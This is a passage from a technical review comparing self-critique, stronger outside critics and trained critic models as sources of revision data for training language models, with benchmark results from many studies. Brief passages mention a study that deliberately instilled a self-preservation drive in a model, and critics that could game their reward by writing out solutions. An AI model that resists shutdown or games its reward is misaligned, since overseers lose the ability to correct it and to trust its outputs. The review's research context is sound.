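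This result favors self-critique, but GPT-4o was hardly a stronger critic than the generator, Qwen3-8B. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 40.0% of AIME 2024, while Wang, Yue and Chen report 9.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored higher on science and general knowledge, but the training questions were all mathematics. The comparison is best read as one between self-critique and a separate critic of roughly equal ability.

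The answer key also helped both critics. Qwen3-8B saw the right answer while writing its critiques, so it didn't have to discover that its solution was wrong. When GPT-4o's verdict disagreed with the answer key, the researchers had it write another critique. A strong critic is most likely to differ from a weak one in knowing whether an answer is right, but here that knowledge came largely from the answer key.

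Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which Qwen3-8B had no access to the right answers. It scored 66.09%, no better than simply telling the generator that its answer was wrong. This version also used the model's own verdicts instead of the answer key to assign rewards, so the 2-point drop from 68.13% could come from worse critiques, wrong rewards or both.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base compare separate critics with each other and don't include self-critique. The scores differ by only 1.2 points, and a 7-billion-parameter critic with specialised training beat a general model more than 50 times its size. The critiques' content still had to be sound, because training became unstable and performance fell when the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the conclusions.

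Most of these gains depend on reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also used ordinary fine-tuning to train Qwen3-8B on correct revisions guided by GPT-4o's critiques, and the model averaged 59.45%. It averaged 54.84% when fine-tuned on its own correct first answers and 54.23% when fine-tuned on the critiques themselves. Because the revisions were better training data than the critiques, results from studies that train on critiques may not carry over to revision data.

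Critique-GRPO also failed in another group's test, even with a stronger critic. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* reports using the method to train two smaller Qwen3 models with critiques from the stronger 4-billion-parameter model. The 1.7-billion-parameter generator fell from 34.07% to 31.85% on six mathematics benchmarks, and the 0.6-billion-parameter one fell from 16.43% to 14.23%. GRPO without critiques raised them to 45.38% and 21.06%. Zhang and colleagues had found that training degraded if revisions made up too large a share of the group, so the method may need careful tuning for each generator.

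### More usable revisions, or better ones?

Filtering with an answer key may explain part of the difference between these studies. Self-critique roughly matched the other critics when an answer key was used, but GPT-4o's critiques beat GPT-4o-mini's by 5 points without one. The studies also used different models, critics and training methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. But a filter should narrow the gap between critics, because it removes bad critiques and the weaker critic writes more of them. A stronger critic can still supply more examples that pass the filter, or examples that are better in ways the filter can't detect.

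More attempts per question can partly make up for self-critique producing fewer correct revisions. Suppose that 10% of attempts at a hard question lead to a correct revision with self-critique, and 20% do with a stronger critic. With one attempt at each of 100 such questions, the filter passes about 10 revisions with self-critique and 20 with the stronger critic. With eight independent attempts at each, the expected number of questions with at least one correct revision is 57 with self-critique and 83 with the stronger critic. With 16 attempts, it is 81 and 97.

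On some questions, self-critique will never work, however many attempts the generator makes, because it lacks the necessary knowledge. A stronger critic's most valuable contribution is likely to be revisions on those questions. The number of such revisions depends on how many questions the generator fails and how many of those it can answer correctly with the critic's help.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a critic. They took three generators that had finished ordinary reinforcement learning and collected the training questions that each still got wrong in all four attempts. GPT-4o then criticised the wrong answers, and the generators revised them. The results below are for the revised answers, without further training.

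| Generator | Questions still failed | Failed questions repaired after a bare "incorrect" | Failed questions repaired with GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.07% | 7.05% | 55.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.18% | 11.21% | 66.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.75% | 8.67% | 20.00% |

GPT-4o's critiques made many new questions usable for the two base models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, they repaired about 640 of the 4,000 training questions. Qwen3-8B failed only about 150 questions, and GPT-4o's critiques repaired about 30 of them. A better critic could therefore add little data for Qwen3-8B, which may be one reason why self-critique and GPT-4o tied on this model. A harder set of training questions might have led to different results for the two critics. The researchers didn't count repairs from self-critique, so it isn't clear how many of the repaired questions needed GPT-4o.

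More examples don't always produce a better model. Wang, Song and colleagues trained their 7B model on 1,000 self-critiques that corrected wrong solutions, and it averaged 60.8% over four benchmarks. When they added between 500 and 3,000 critiques that confirmed right solutions, the average stayed between 60.2% and 61.7%. In another experiment with their 1.5B model, the gains levelled off as the training set grew from 1,000 to 6,000 critiques. A stronger critic would therefore have to supply corrections that self-critique can't, not just more of the same kind.

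The quality of each example matters too, because a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The clearest evidence comes from the main experiment in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*. A 4-billion-parameter model that had the right answer listed the errors in a wrong solution by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. After reading the critique and the right answer, the smaller model kept its solution up to the last error and rewrote the rest. As in the method of Jin and colleagues, training then moved the smaller model's word probabilities towards those of a teacher that could see the critique. But here the teacher was the larger model, and the training text was the rewritten part of the solution.

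With both the critique and the right answer, the smaller model averaged 54.57% in one training run. It averaged 53.72% with the critique alone and 48.67% with the right answer alone. The last figure is lower than the 50.08% it averaged when the teacher's probabilities guided its original solutions, without any rewriting. The researchers think this is probably because a model that knows the answer can write it down without correcting the reasoning behind it. A filter that checks only the final answer would pass many of these rewrites.

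Much of the benefit did not depend on specific advice, though. Replacing both the critique and the answer with general feedback still gave 53.11%, only 0.6 points less than the critique alone. The researchers treat differences below about 0.5 points as comparable to the variation between training runs. In this version the larger model presumably still chose where the rewrite began, so the comparison may understate the critic's contribution. The 1.7-billion-parameter model might have found those points well enough itself, but the study did not test self-critique.

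A stricter filter can remove some of the poor examples that pass a check against an answer key. Jin and colleagues added their relevance check because a revision can be correct even when the critique was vague or irrelevant and did not help.

Wang, Song and colleagues' results give weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1's critiques were better even after filtering. They counted words that signal reflection and calculated what share of them appeared in correct answers. The share was 0.26 for the starting model, 0.38 after training on self-critiques and 0.49 after training on DeepSeek-R1's. If these words were equally common in right and wrong answers, the share would match the accuracy, which was about 0.60 for both trained models. Both models still used these words more in wrong answers, but the gap was smaller for the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques. This measure can't show whether any particular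 reflection helped.

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) examined how critique quality affects the training signal at each sentence, in a method where the teacher scores the student's text while reading a critique. The signal rose only at sentences that contained errors, and it rose less when the student wrote the critique than when it came from an "oracle", a source the study treats as reliable. A better critic may therefore teach more per example when the critique directly shapes the training signal. When training uses only the finished revision, a better critique helps the generator only if it leads to a better answer.

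## What is gained by training a model as a critic?

In critic training, the critic writes several critiques of one answer, and a reviser rewrites the answer once using each critique. The critiques that lead to the best revisions earn the highest rewards.

Suppose the generator has answered 31 to the pens problem and the critic writes four critiques. Two of them question the subtraction, and the generator then reaches 29, so each earns a reward of 1. Another wrongly disputes the 36, and the last approves the answer. Both leave the answer wrong and earn 0. Most recent critic training uses GRPO, usually in a form that also divides by the spread of the rewards:

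advantage of a critique = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two useful critiques get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. Training makes the useful ones more probable. The problem, original answer and reviser are the same for all four critiques, so apart from chance, any difference in whether the revisions succeed comes from the critique. Under the same rule, a critique that leads the reviser to replace a right answer with a wrong one gets a reward of 0, so the critic also learns to avoid such critiques.

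If a critic is rewarded when the revision is correct, nobody has to define a good critique in advance. But the critic can usually earn the full reward by writing out the solution without explaining the fault. Xie and colleagues therefore tell their critic not to give direct solutions.

### Early trained critics

The first trained critics mostly imitated critiques written by people. CriticGPT, a code-reviewing model that OpenAI published in 2024, still relied heavily on human annotation, and Xie and colleagues argue that this reliance limits how far the approach can scale.

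Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, had already tried rewarding the critic for its results. They trained a critic with 770 million parameters to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times larger whose weights they could not change. When asked to put lists of words in alphabetical order, GPT-3 initially got 63.7% of the lists right. This fell to 38.9% after it revised them with help from a critic that had only imitated example critiques. When the critic was also trained with reinforcement learning, GPT-3 got 66.1% right after revision.

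The imitating critic had learned from lists that a program had deliberately corrupted, and GPT-3 makes different mistakes. Rewarding the critic for GPT-3's actual revisions corrected the mismatch. But the fixed instruction "Improve the answer" reached 65.9%, so on this task the critic added almost nothing over a plain request. It helped more with planning everyday activities, where the revised plans scored 22.1 for word overlap with correct plans, compared with 15.8 for the plain request and 40.7 for human critiques. All these scores are for revised answers, and GPT-3 itself did not learn from those answers.

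### Twice the repairs, half the damage

Xie and colleagues used a two-stage method called CTRL to train a copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to criticise programs written by the original model, which stayed fixed.

The researchers first ran each program on test cases and turned the result into a hint. If a program failed some tests, the hint included the input, the expected output and the actual output. If it failed them all, the hint was to start over. The model wrote critiques with the hint, and the copy then learned to write the same critiques without it. In the second stage, the copy wrote eight critiques of each program, and a critique received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test. The training set contained 18,820 programming problems.

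The table gives the results on CodeContests after one revision, with repairs and damage as shares of all problems. The generator always revised its own programs.

| What the generator read | Solved | Repairs | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first attempt) | 7.88% | – | – |
| Self-critique | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| GPT-4o's critique | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| Trained copy, after stage one | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
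| Trained copy, after both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Self-critique written with test results in view | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |

The trained critic led to twice as many repairs as self-critique and less than half the damage. Without seeing any test results, it also critiqued as well as the untrained model did when shown them.

The trained critic leads GPT-4o only because its critiques spoiled fewer correct solutions. GPT-4o's critiques led to slightly more repairs. If unit tests kept only the true repairs, the two critics would therefore supply about the same amount of revision data, each about twice as much as self-critique. The percentages fit a set of 165 problems attempted five times, which makes the trained critic's lead about two problems over GPT-4o and between five and six over self-critique.

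The first stage of training made the critic better at telling right programs from wrong ones, raising its macro F1 score from 61.19 to 68.55. However, the share of problems solved after revision was no higher than with self-critique, because the revisions that fixed more faulty programs also broke more correct ones. Reinforcement learning barely changed the F1 score, which reached 69.10, but it cut the rate of such breakages from 3.03% to 0.85%. A critic selected for how well it judges answers may therefore be a poor choice for producing revisions.

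The low damage mattered more over several rounds of critique and revision. After five rounds, the generator solved 16.24% of the problems with the trained critic, 12.48% with GPT-4o and 9.21% with self-critique.

Xie and colleagues did not train a generator on any of these revisions, but the size of the changes suggests that the revisions might suit some training methods better than others. Programs changed more with the trained critic than with self-critique. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.313 with the trained critic and 0.482 with self-critique, where 1 means identical code. Larger rewrites may be needed to fix hard problems, but preference pairs work best when the two answers differ only in the parts that make one better.

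### The same critic with a stronger generator

Xie and colleagues also used their critic on programs written by GPT-4o, without further training. The table shows the share of problems solved on three benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains recent programming problems and MBPP+ contains basic ones.

| Critic for GPT-4o | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
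| GPT-4o itself | 20.97% | 34.82% | 77.41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 20.24% | 35.36% | 76.67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, trained as a critic | 23.03% | 33.39% | 77.83% |

The critic slightly lowered GPT-4o's CodeContests score before training and raised it by 2.4 points afterward. On LiveCodeBench, the trained critic did worse than both the untrained critic and self-critique. Training reduced repairs from 3.93% to 2.14% and slightly increased damage. The gap between the trained and untrained critics is only about two problems, but we can't assume that a critic trained against one generator will help another on every kind of task.

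A possible reason is that the trained critic encourages slow programs. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs ran out of time after it revised them with the trained critic's advice, compared with 10.54% of its first attempts and 8.93% of its revisions guided by GPT-4o. In one published example, the original program counted two kinds of substring in two quick passes and added the results, so it double-counted any substring that was of both kinds. The trained critic advised checking every substring with nested loops, which gives the right count but takes far longer on long inputs. Xie and colleagues describe such solutions as more comprehensive, but including them in revision data could teach a generator to prefer brute force.

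### From better revisions to a better generator

Kim and colleagues trained the generator, Qwen3-8B, on the revisions. Writing tasks have no unit tests to supply the critic's reward, so they used gpt-oss-120B as a judge. The judge reads the prompt, the original answer, the critique and the revision together. It first rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser followed the critique, whether that weakness improved and whether the revision still fits the prompt. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore, which is the critic's reward.

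The paper compares this reward with two simpler ones. One depends only on whether the revision is better than the original, so it can reward a useless critique when the generator improves its answer on its own. The other depends only on the critique, so it can reward advice the generator can't carry out.

The table shows scores out of 100 on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. The middle column shows scores for all revisions, before any filtering. The last column shows scores for a generator's first answers after DPO on 6,000 pairs.

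| Critic | Revised answers | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| None (original answers, untrained generator) | 72.33 | 72.33 |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| 8B critic rewarded for the critique alone | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| 8B critic rewarded for the revision alone | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| 8B critic rewarded with TAIScore | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| The same, updated in turn with the generator | not reported | 76.72 |

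The small trained critic beat a model 15 times its size, both in the revisions and in the generator trained on them. Its advantage was 1.29 points in the revisions but only 0.55 in the trained generator. The judge removed revisions that were no better than the originals, which probably helped the untrained critic more, since it produced more of them. The critic rewarded for the critique alone led to better revisions than gpt-oss-120B but to a slightly worse generator.

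Differences of half a point are small for this kind of experiment. The reported margins of about 0.1 points reflect only variation across three samples of each trained generator's answers, not variation between training runs. The human ratings give the result more weight. Three annotators compared answers to 50 of the prompts without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the generator trained with the TAIScore critic on 35 prompts and the one trained with gpt-oss-120B on 7. They also preferred the TAIScore-trained generator to the untrained one by 42 prompts to 3. The TAIScore critic also led on the other benchmarks, which cover long-form writing and research reports.

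The larger model, gpt-oss-120B, contributed to the small critic's success by supplying every reward. After training on thousands of these judgments, the 8-billion-parameter critic did better than the larger model did with a single prompt. To check that the rewards did not merely reflect one judge's biases, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the revisions. When both judges clearly favored one of two revisions of the same answer, they agreed 77.9% of the time.

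### How much did the content of the critique matter?

Kim and colleagues found that revising each answer with the trained critic's critique of it raised the WritingBench score by 2.78 points. In their controls, revising without a critique raised the score by 0.97, revising with general advice by 1.01, and revising with critiques of other answers by 0.55. About two-thirds of the trained critic's benefit therefore depended on what it said about the particular answer.

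The controls cover only the revised answers. The study did not train a generator on plain rewrites that passed the same judge, and doing so might have recovered much of the 3-point gain that came with gpt-oss-120B's critiques.

It also did not train a generator with critiques from an untrained Qwen3-8B, which is the self-critique condition. The most important comparison is therefore still missing, because the untrained critic in the main test was also a much larger model. The only indication comes from a separate test, in which Qwen3-8B improved by 0.094 points more out of 10 (roughly 0.9 on the 100-point scale) when it revised with critiques from Qwen3-32B instead of its own. After filtering, this difference could have an even smaller effect on a trained generator.

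### Advice the generator can use

Critic training helps partly because the critic learns what its generator can do. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same Qwen3-8B checkpoint, each with a different model revising the answers, then used all three to build training pairs for Qwen3-8B.

| Model the critic trained with | Score of the trained Qwen3-8B generator |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 |
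| Qwen3-4B | 75.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.96 |

Both mismatched critics led to a weaker generator than the untrained gpt-oss-120B did (75.41). Critic training therefore helped in this comparison only when the critic had trained with the model it would later critique.

An example from the same study shows how a generator can fail to follow good advice. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each critiqued Qwen3-8B's draft of a martial-arts story. Qwen3-8B's critique recommended local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the ending more social impact, and the generator made most of them. Qwen3-32B's critique recommended a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the villain's motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated this critique higher, at 9.00 out of 10 against 8.33, but the generator adopted only isolated pieces of it. The generator scored 3.50 for following this critique,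 against 8.75 for the simpler one. The researchers chose this case because it shows the problem clearly, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

A stronger critic's advantage is often smaller than you would expect from its knowledge. This may be because the generator has to carry out the advice, and a general-purpose model acting as critic gets no feedback on whether the generator can.

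### A trained critic in a self-training loop

In ordinary self-training, a generator attempts each problem several times and learns from its correct answers. It rarely solves the hard problems, so the training set fills with easy ones. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a trained critic to turn some of the failed attempts into correct ones.

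The researchers trained their critic, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on 76,321 critiques by GPT-4o, in a dataset built with a method called AutoMathCritique. Some of the faulty solutions being critiqued contained errors that arose naturally. The researchers produced others by raising the randomness partway through a correct solution or by having a model insert a mistake. GPT-4o was given a correct solution or a description of the error and then wrote a step-by-step critique. The researchers kept a critique only if it led to the right answer in more than three of ten revisions.

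In each of three rounds, the generator attempted every training problem ten times. The critic commented on the wrong answers, and the generator revised them. The training set included both the correct first attempts and the correct revisions. The results below are for the trained generator's first answers, without a critic.

| Training of the Llama 3 8B generator | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
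|---|---|---|
| Supplied solutions | 54.8% | 17.2% |
| Ordinary self-training | 64.6% | 20.2% |
| Self-training with the critic | 75.5% | 31.3% |

Adding the critic during training raised accuracy by about 11 points on both GSM8K and MATH, and increased the share of hard problems in the training set. After this training, giving the generator the critic at test time added only 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on MATH. The generator had apparently already gained most of the critic's benefit by training on the revisions.

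Some of the gain came from extra computation on hard problems, because every wrong answer got several critiques and revisions. Without this extra computation, accuracy on MATH was 27.9%. Using it for several revisions based on one critique, instead of several different critiques, gave 31.6%, so variety in the critiques brought no benefit on MATH, although it helped slightly on GSM8K. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the loop with the critic reached 25.5% on MATH with only three first attempts per problem, well above ordinary self-training with ten.

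This is strong evidence that revisions guided by a trained critic can improve a generator, but it doesn't show that self-critique would have done worse, because Xi and colleagues didn't test a loop in which the generator wrote its own critiques. Their critic had also learned from GPT-4o, so their loop may have worked mainly by passing on a stronger model's knowledge.

### Learning to criticise without a stronger model

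In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a method called SCRIT to train Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own critiques of mathematical solutions, without a stronger critic.

On its own, the model tended to approve wrong solutions. The researchers therefore gave it a correct solution to the same problem, written by one of seven other models and checked against the answer key. The model studied this reference, went through the solution under review until it found an error, and wrote a correction. It then checked the correction in a separate step, and 51.4% of the critiques passed. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 170,000 of them, leaving out the reference solutions so that it had to learn to find errors without them.

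The table shows how often the model reached the right answer after criticising and correcting a solution, averaged over eight sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Solutions under review | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong solutions | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| Half right, half wrong | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's own solutions | 61.7% | 62.9% |

A model can become a much better critic without a stronger model to imitate, provided that correct solutions are available during training. But the gain was smallest, at 1.2 points, when the model critiqued its own solutions, which are the ones a self-critique pipeline has to revise. Most of that gain came from one set of science questions, MMLU-STEM, where accuracy rose by 7.9 points. Accuracy rose slightly on three of the other seven sets, did not change on two, and fell on two.

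There are two likely reasons. Many of the model's own solutions were already right, which left less to correct. The remaining errors were its own, which are harder for it to find than errors by weaker models. Five of the seven models that wrote the training solutions had only 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

Tang and colleagues also trained a critic by inserting errors into correct solutions. CriticGPT's training was similar, but people inserted its bugs, whereas here the model inserted the errors itself, mostly simple arithmetic slips and confused variables. With the full training set, this critic's average over the three conditions fell from 53.0% to 49.0%, while SCRIT's rose to 58.3%. As in the alphabetical task of Akyürek and colleagues, training on artificial errors prepared the critic poorly for real ones.

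SCRIT's critic writes the corrected solution itself, so these results reflect both its skill at criticism and its skill at problem-solving. The study did not use the corrections to train a generator.

### When the generator outgrows its critic

A critic trained for one generator may become less useful as that generator learns. Kim and colleagues tried to address this by alternating between updating the critic and updating the generator for three rounds. The generator's score rose from 75.96 to 76.72 with the same total number of prompts and pairs, and annotators preferred its answers on 36 prompts, against 5 for the generator trained in one stage. However, alternating also meant that later pairs came from the improved generator, which might have helped even if the critic had not changed.

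Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, ran the missing control in a different setting. Their method, ECHO, trains agents, models that act over many steps to complete tasks such as shopping on a simulated website or carrying out science experiments in a text-based world. The critic starts from the same model as the generator but has its own weights. It reads the agent's attempt and its official score, then gives at most two suggestions. The agent tries again with each of eight different critiques, and both models learn from the new scores.

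The critic's reward gives more credit for improving an attempt that was already good. If s0 and s1 are the scores before and after the critique, on a scale from 0 to 1,

reward = log( (1.1 − s0) ÷ (1.1 − s1) )

The critic receives a reward of about 0.29 for raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95, but only about 0.05 for raising one from 0.10 to 0.15. Without this extra weight on improvements to high scores, it would have little incentive to look for the small faults that remain late in training.

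The table compares ECHO with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a version that has frozen critic weights. The averages cover four environments, of which SciWorld is the one with science experiments.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, average | Qwen3-4B, SciWorld | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-7B, SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 70.6 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Frozen critic | 69.5 | 68.6 | 73.0 | 72.2 |
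| Critic updated with the generator | 77.9 | 82.9 | 79.0 | 85.6 |

On SciWorld, both agents scored about 10 points lower with the frozen critic than with no critic. Li and colleagues attribute this to stale advice. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose Qwen3-4B's failures early, midway and late in training. Early on, the agent struggled with the basic rules of its environment, and later it made subtler planning errors. The updated critic changed along with the agent, and on SciWorld the share of its critiques that named a precise error grew from 10% to 47%.

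Staleness was probably not the frozen critic's only problem, though. The critic seems to have been an untrained copy of the starting model, so its poor results may reflect a lack of critic training as much as a failure to keep up. To isolate staleness, a study would have to train a critic with an early version of the generator and then freeze it. The training curves offer some evidence of staleness, since the frozen critic helped at first on the shopping task and fell behind later.

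The agents in this study used reinforcement learning on their new attempts, with the critique still in the prompt, so the results may not apply to training on a stored set of revisions. *RLAC* (2025) also reports that a critic trained alongside the generator works better than a fixed one. Its critic identifies one likely fault in an answer, such as a false claim in a biography, and an outside checker decides whether the fault is real. The generator learns from these verdicts without revising its answers.

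### Does the gain come from separation or from training?

A separate critic trained from a copy of the generator starts with all of the generator's knowledge and blind spots. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen critiques that the copy already sometimes writes. If all eight of its critiques of an answer fail, it learns nothing from that answer. This training therefore suits errors that the model could find but usually overlooks. Errors beyond the model's knowledge need an outside source, such as the test results in CTRL's first stage or GPT-4o's critiques in the work of Xi and colleagues.

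The evidence suggests that training matters more than separate weights. An untrained copy of the generator gives the same critiques as the generator, so the rise from 8.36% to 11.76% on CodeContests must come from training the copy. In ECHO, an untrained separate critic gave worse results on average than no critic. A different model can also help without critic training. GPT-4o's critiques raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score to 10.67%, but GPT-4o was also a stronger programmer.

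If training is what matters, training the generator to critique its own work might help just as much. Xi and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained a single model to check and correct each step as it worked, using 4,000 examples built from critiques, and it solved 24.9% of the MATH problems. A generator with a separate trained critic solved 27.2%, and a single model trained to rewrite its whole answer without writing a critique solved 21.1%. The separate critic did best, but it had much more training data available, since the dataset contains more than 38,000 critiques of MATH solutions. All three figures measure accuracy at test time, not the performance of generators trained on the revisions.

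Keeping the critic separate has practical advantages even if it adds no knowledge. Developers can train it for a generator whose weights they can't change, as Akyürek and colleagues did with GPT-3, and they can update it without altering the generator's other abilities. To find out whether a separate critic also gives better revision data, a study would have to give the same critic training to the generator and to a separate copy, have each criticise the same answers, and train fresh generators on the two sets of revisions.

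## Does it matter which model writes the revised text?

A stronger model can point out what is wrong with an answer and leave the generator to fix it, or rewrite the answer itself. Both approaches add some of the stronger model's knowledge to the training set. But a rewrite also adds that model's vocabulary, layout and habits, so the generator is trained on text it would rarely have produced.

Yang and colleagues' notation lists the generator, critic and reviser in that order. If G is the generator and S is the stronger model, self-critique is P(G, G, G), outside advice is P(G, S, G) and outside text is P(G, S, S). Moving from self-critique to outside advice changes only the criticism, while moving to outside text also changes which model writes the revision.

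### Text that the generator finds unlikely

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp( −average of log p over the words of the text )

Here p is the probability the model gives each word, so a perplexity of 1 means that every word had a probability of 100%. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* reports perplexity for a 3-billion-parameter model on two visual tasks, reading clocks and solving jigsaws. The median was 1.75 for the model's own attempts, 3.29 for the same attempts after an expert model edited only what needed correcting, and 8.16 for solutions the expert wrote itself. These correspond to typical word probabilities of about 57%, 30% and 12%.

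Words to which the model assigns a low probability cause large weight updates. The training loss for a word is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes that learning such words causes forgetting by disrupting what the model could already do. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting to a narrower group, the words that contradict a confident prediction. Updates are smaller when the model is merely unsure. The study found a cluster of these conflicts in ordinary fine-tuning data but not in text the model had generated itself.

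A revision has to contain some surprising words for the model to learn anything from it. In the pens problem, the surprising part should be 29. If another model turns the whole answer into a bulleted list with a cheerful introduction, most of the surprising words will have nothing to do with the subtraction.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a fairly direct test with text. The researchers tried to instil either concern for animal welfare or a drive for self-preservation in a model, and varied which model wrote the first response and which rewrote its reasoning. Rewrites by a teacher model strengthened the trait regardless of which model wrote the first response, but they also lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The choice of model for the first response also affected how strong the trait became, so the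 rewriter explains only part of the difference.

Developers can reduce forgetting by rewriting outside text in the generator's style. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trained a model to rewrite expert demonstrations this way, and models trained on the rewritten demonstrations forgot less.

### When a preference pair teaches authorship

Preference training reinforces every difference between the preferred answer (y1) and the rejected one (y0). If an outside model wrote every preferred answer and the generator wrote every rejected one, a model can lower its DPO loss just by learning the outside model's style.

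Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a single feature, such as the use of bullet points, gives away. Suppose the feature appears in a share p₁ of preferred answers and a share p₀ of rejected ones. Someone who saw only that feature, and guessed when both answers had it or neither did, could pick out the preferred answer with

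accuracy = ½ + ½ |p₁ − p₀|

If the reviser uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the generator in 30%, guessing which answer is the revision from bullet points alone is 75% accurate. The formula holds for revisions even though its proof assumes that the two answers were written independently. This is because the share of pairs in which only the revision (y1) has the feature, minus the share in which only the original (y0) has it, always equals p₁ − p₀. So if a reviser doesn't change the layout, the layout can't be used to identify the revision, whichever model wrote it. A generator that revises its own work can still make its revisions identifiable, for example by making every one longer.

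Curci and colleagues tested the effect on pairs of complete answers, not revisions. In their single-pair datasets, a larger model always wrote the preferred answer, and a smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. One pair of OLMo 2 models wrote answers of about equal length. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting could tell their answers apart with an AUROC of 83%, where 50% is chance. For another pair, chosen as an extreme case, the AUROC was 100%.

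Training on such pairs did little to improve benchmark scores. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.80 points over four benchmarks from a dataset in which many models wrote the answers and a judge ranked them. With the single-pair datasets, its average fell by 0.14 points. During training, models learned to rank the preferred answer higher about 27% more often on single-pair data, but this did not make them better at the tasks.

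Those datasets also differ in their use of a judge, so Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models without one. Compared with single pairs, this improved the average score of three of the four models they trained, in one case raising the gain from 0.82 points to 2.00. The results were still well below those with the judge, which suggests that authorship explains part of the gap.

Developers still use preference data in which one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), half of the preference pairs for the open model OLMo 3 were made this way, with the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from a much smaller model. A judge ranked the answers in the other half, and OLMo 3's developers found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

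Careful editing avoids many of the differences that arise simply because another model wrote the text. When GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers for D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the average overlap in wording between the two versions was 43%, compared with 24% when it wrote a new answer and 39% between two answers by the Llama model itself. The revisions still had low likelihoods under the Llama model at the start of training, as did GPT-4 Turbo's new answers, and the likelihoods changed in similar ways during training. But the revisions gave much better results because most of the differences within a pair were improvements.

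### A critic's taste for sunsets

An image-generation study comes close to isolating the authorship effect. In Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a user asks for four brown monkeys and the model draws three. A critic then writes a fuller prompt that restores the number but also puts the monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. The model in training sees only the user's prompt. A teacher copy also sees a description of the intended picture and one of the flawed picture, and training aims at

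target = teacher's output for the user's prompt + λ × (output for the intended picture − output for the flawed one)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. In the "cross-author pair", the critic's full description is set against the user's own words with the number changed, "three brown monkeys". In the "twins", both descriptions use the critic's words and differ only in the number, so the log and the sunset cancel out.

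With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and an ordinary critic, both versions raised the prompt-following score from 19.6 to 25.4. The researchers then told the critic to add sunset light to every description. After training on cross-author pairs, 81.9% of test images showed a sunset, compared with 2.2% after training on twins, the same as before training.

The twins also had an extra processing step, which keeps the changed number from affecting how the model encodes the surrounding words. On another image model, leaving this step out raised the sunset rate only from 2.0% to 4.7%, so the matched wording probably accounts for most of the difference. Adding back small amounts of the critic's rewrite supports the same conclusion. At a quarter of its strength in the cross-author pair, 95.4% of images already had sunsets, and images followed the prompt less closely as the amount increased.

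Random mistakes did less damage than a consistent habit. When Li, Chen and colleagues replaced half the critiques with ones meant for other prompts, the twins' score fell from 30.9 to 28.4, and the habit rates didn't change.

The study supports the general point that a model will learn whatever consistently separates the good example from the bad one. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in text, because its two "authors" are two ways of wording a prompt for the same image model, and the researchers planted the sunset habit. A text reviser's quirks are usually milder, though they enter the training target directly. Rewriting can also be useful in itself. In *UniEvo-VL* (2026), another image study, learning from prompts that a rewriter had expanded without seeing any picture raised the score from 13 to 32, while learning from corrective feedback raised it to 39.

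Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, used a similar contrast on text. As in Jin and colleagues' method, a copy of the model acts as teacher, but here it reads a worked solution instead of a critique. Each word of the student's answer gets the signal

½ log( probability after reading a right solution ÷ probability after reading a wrong one )

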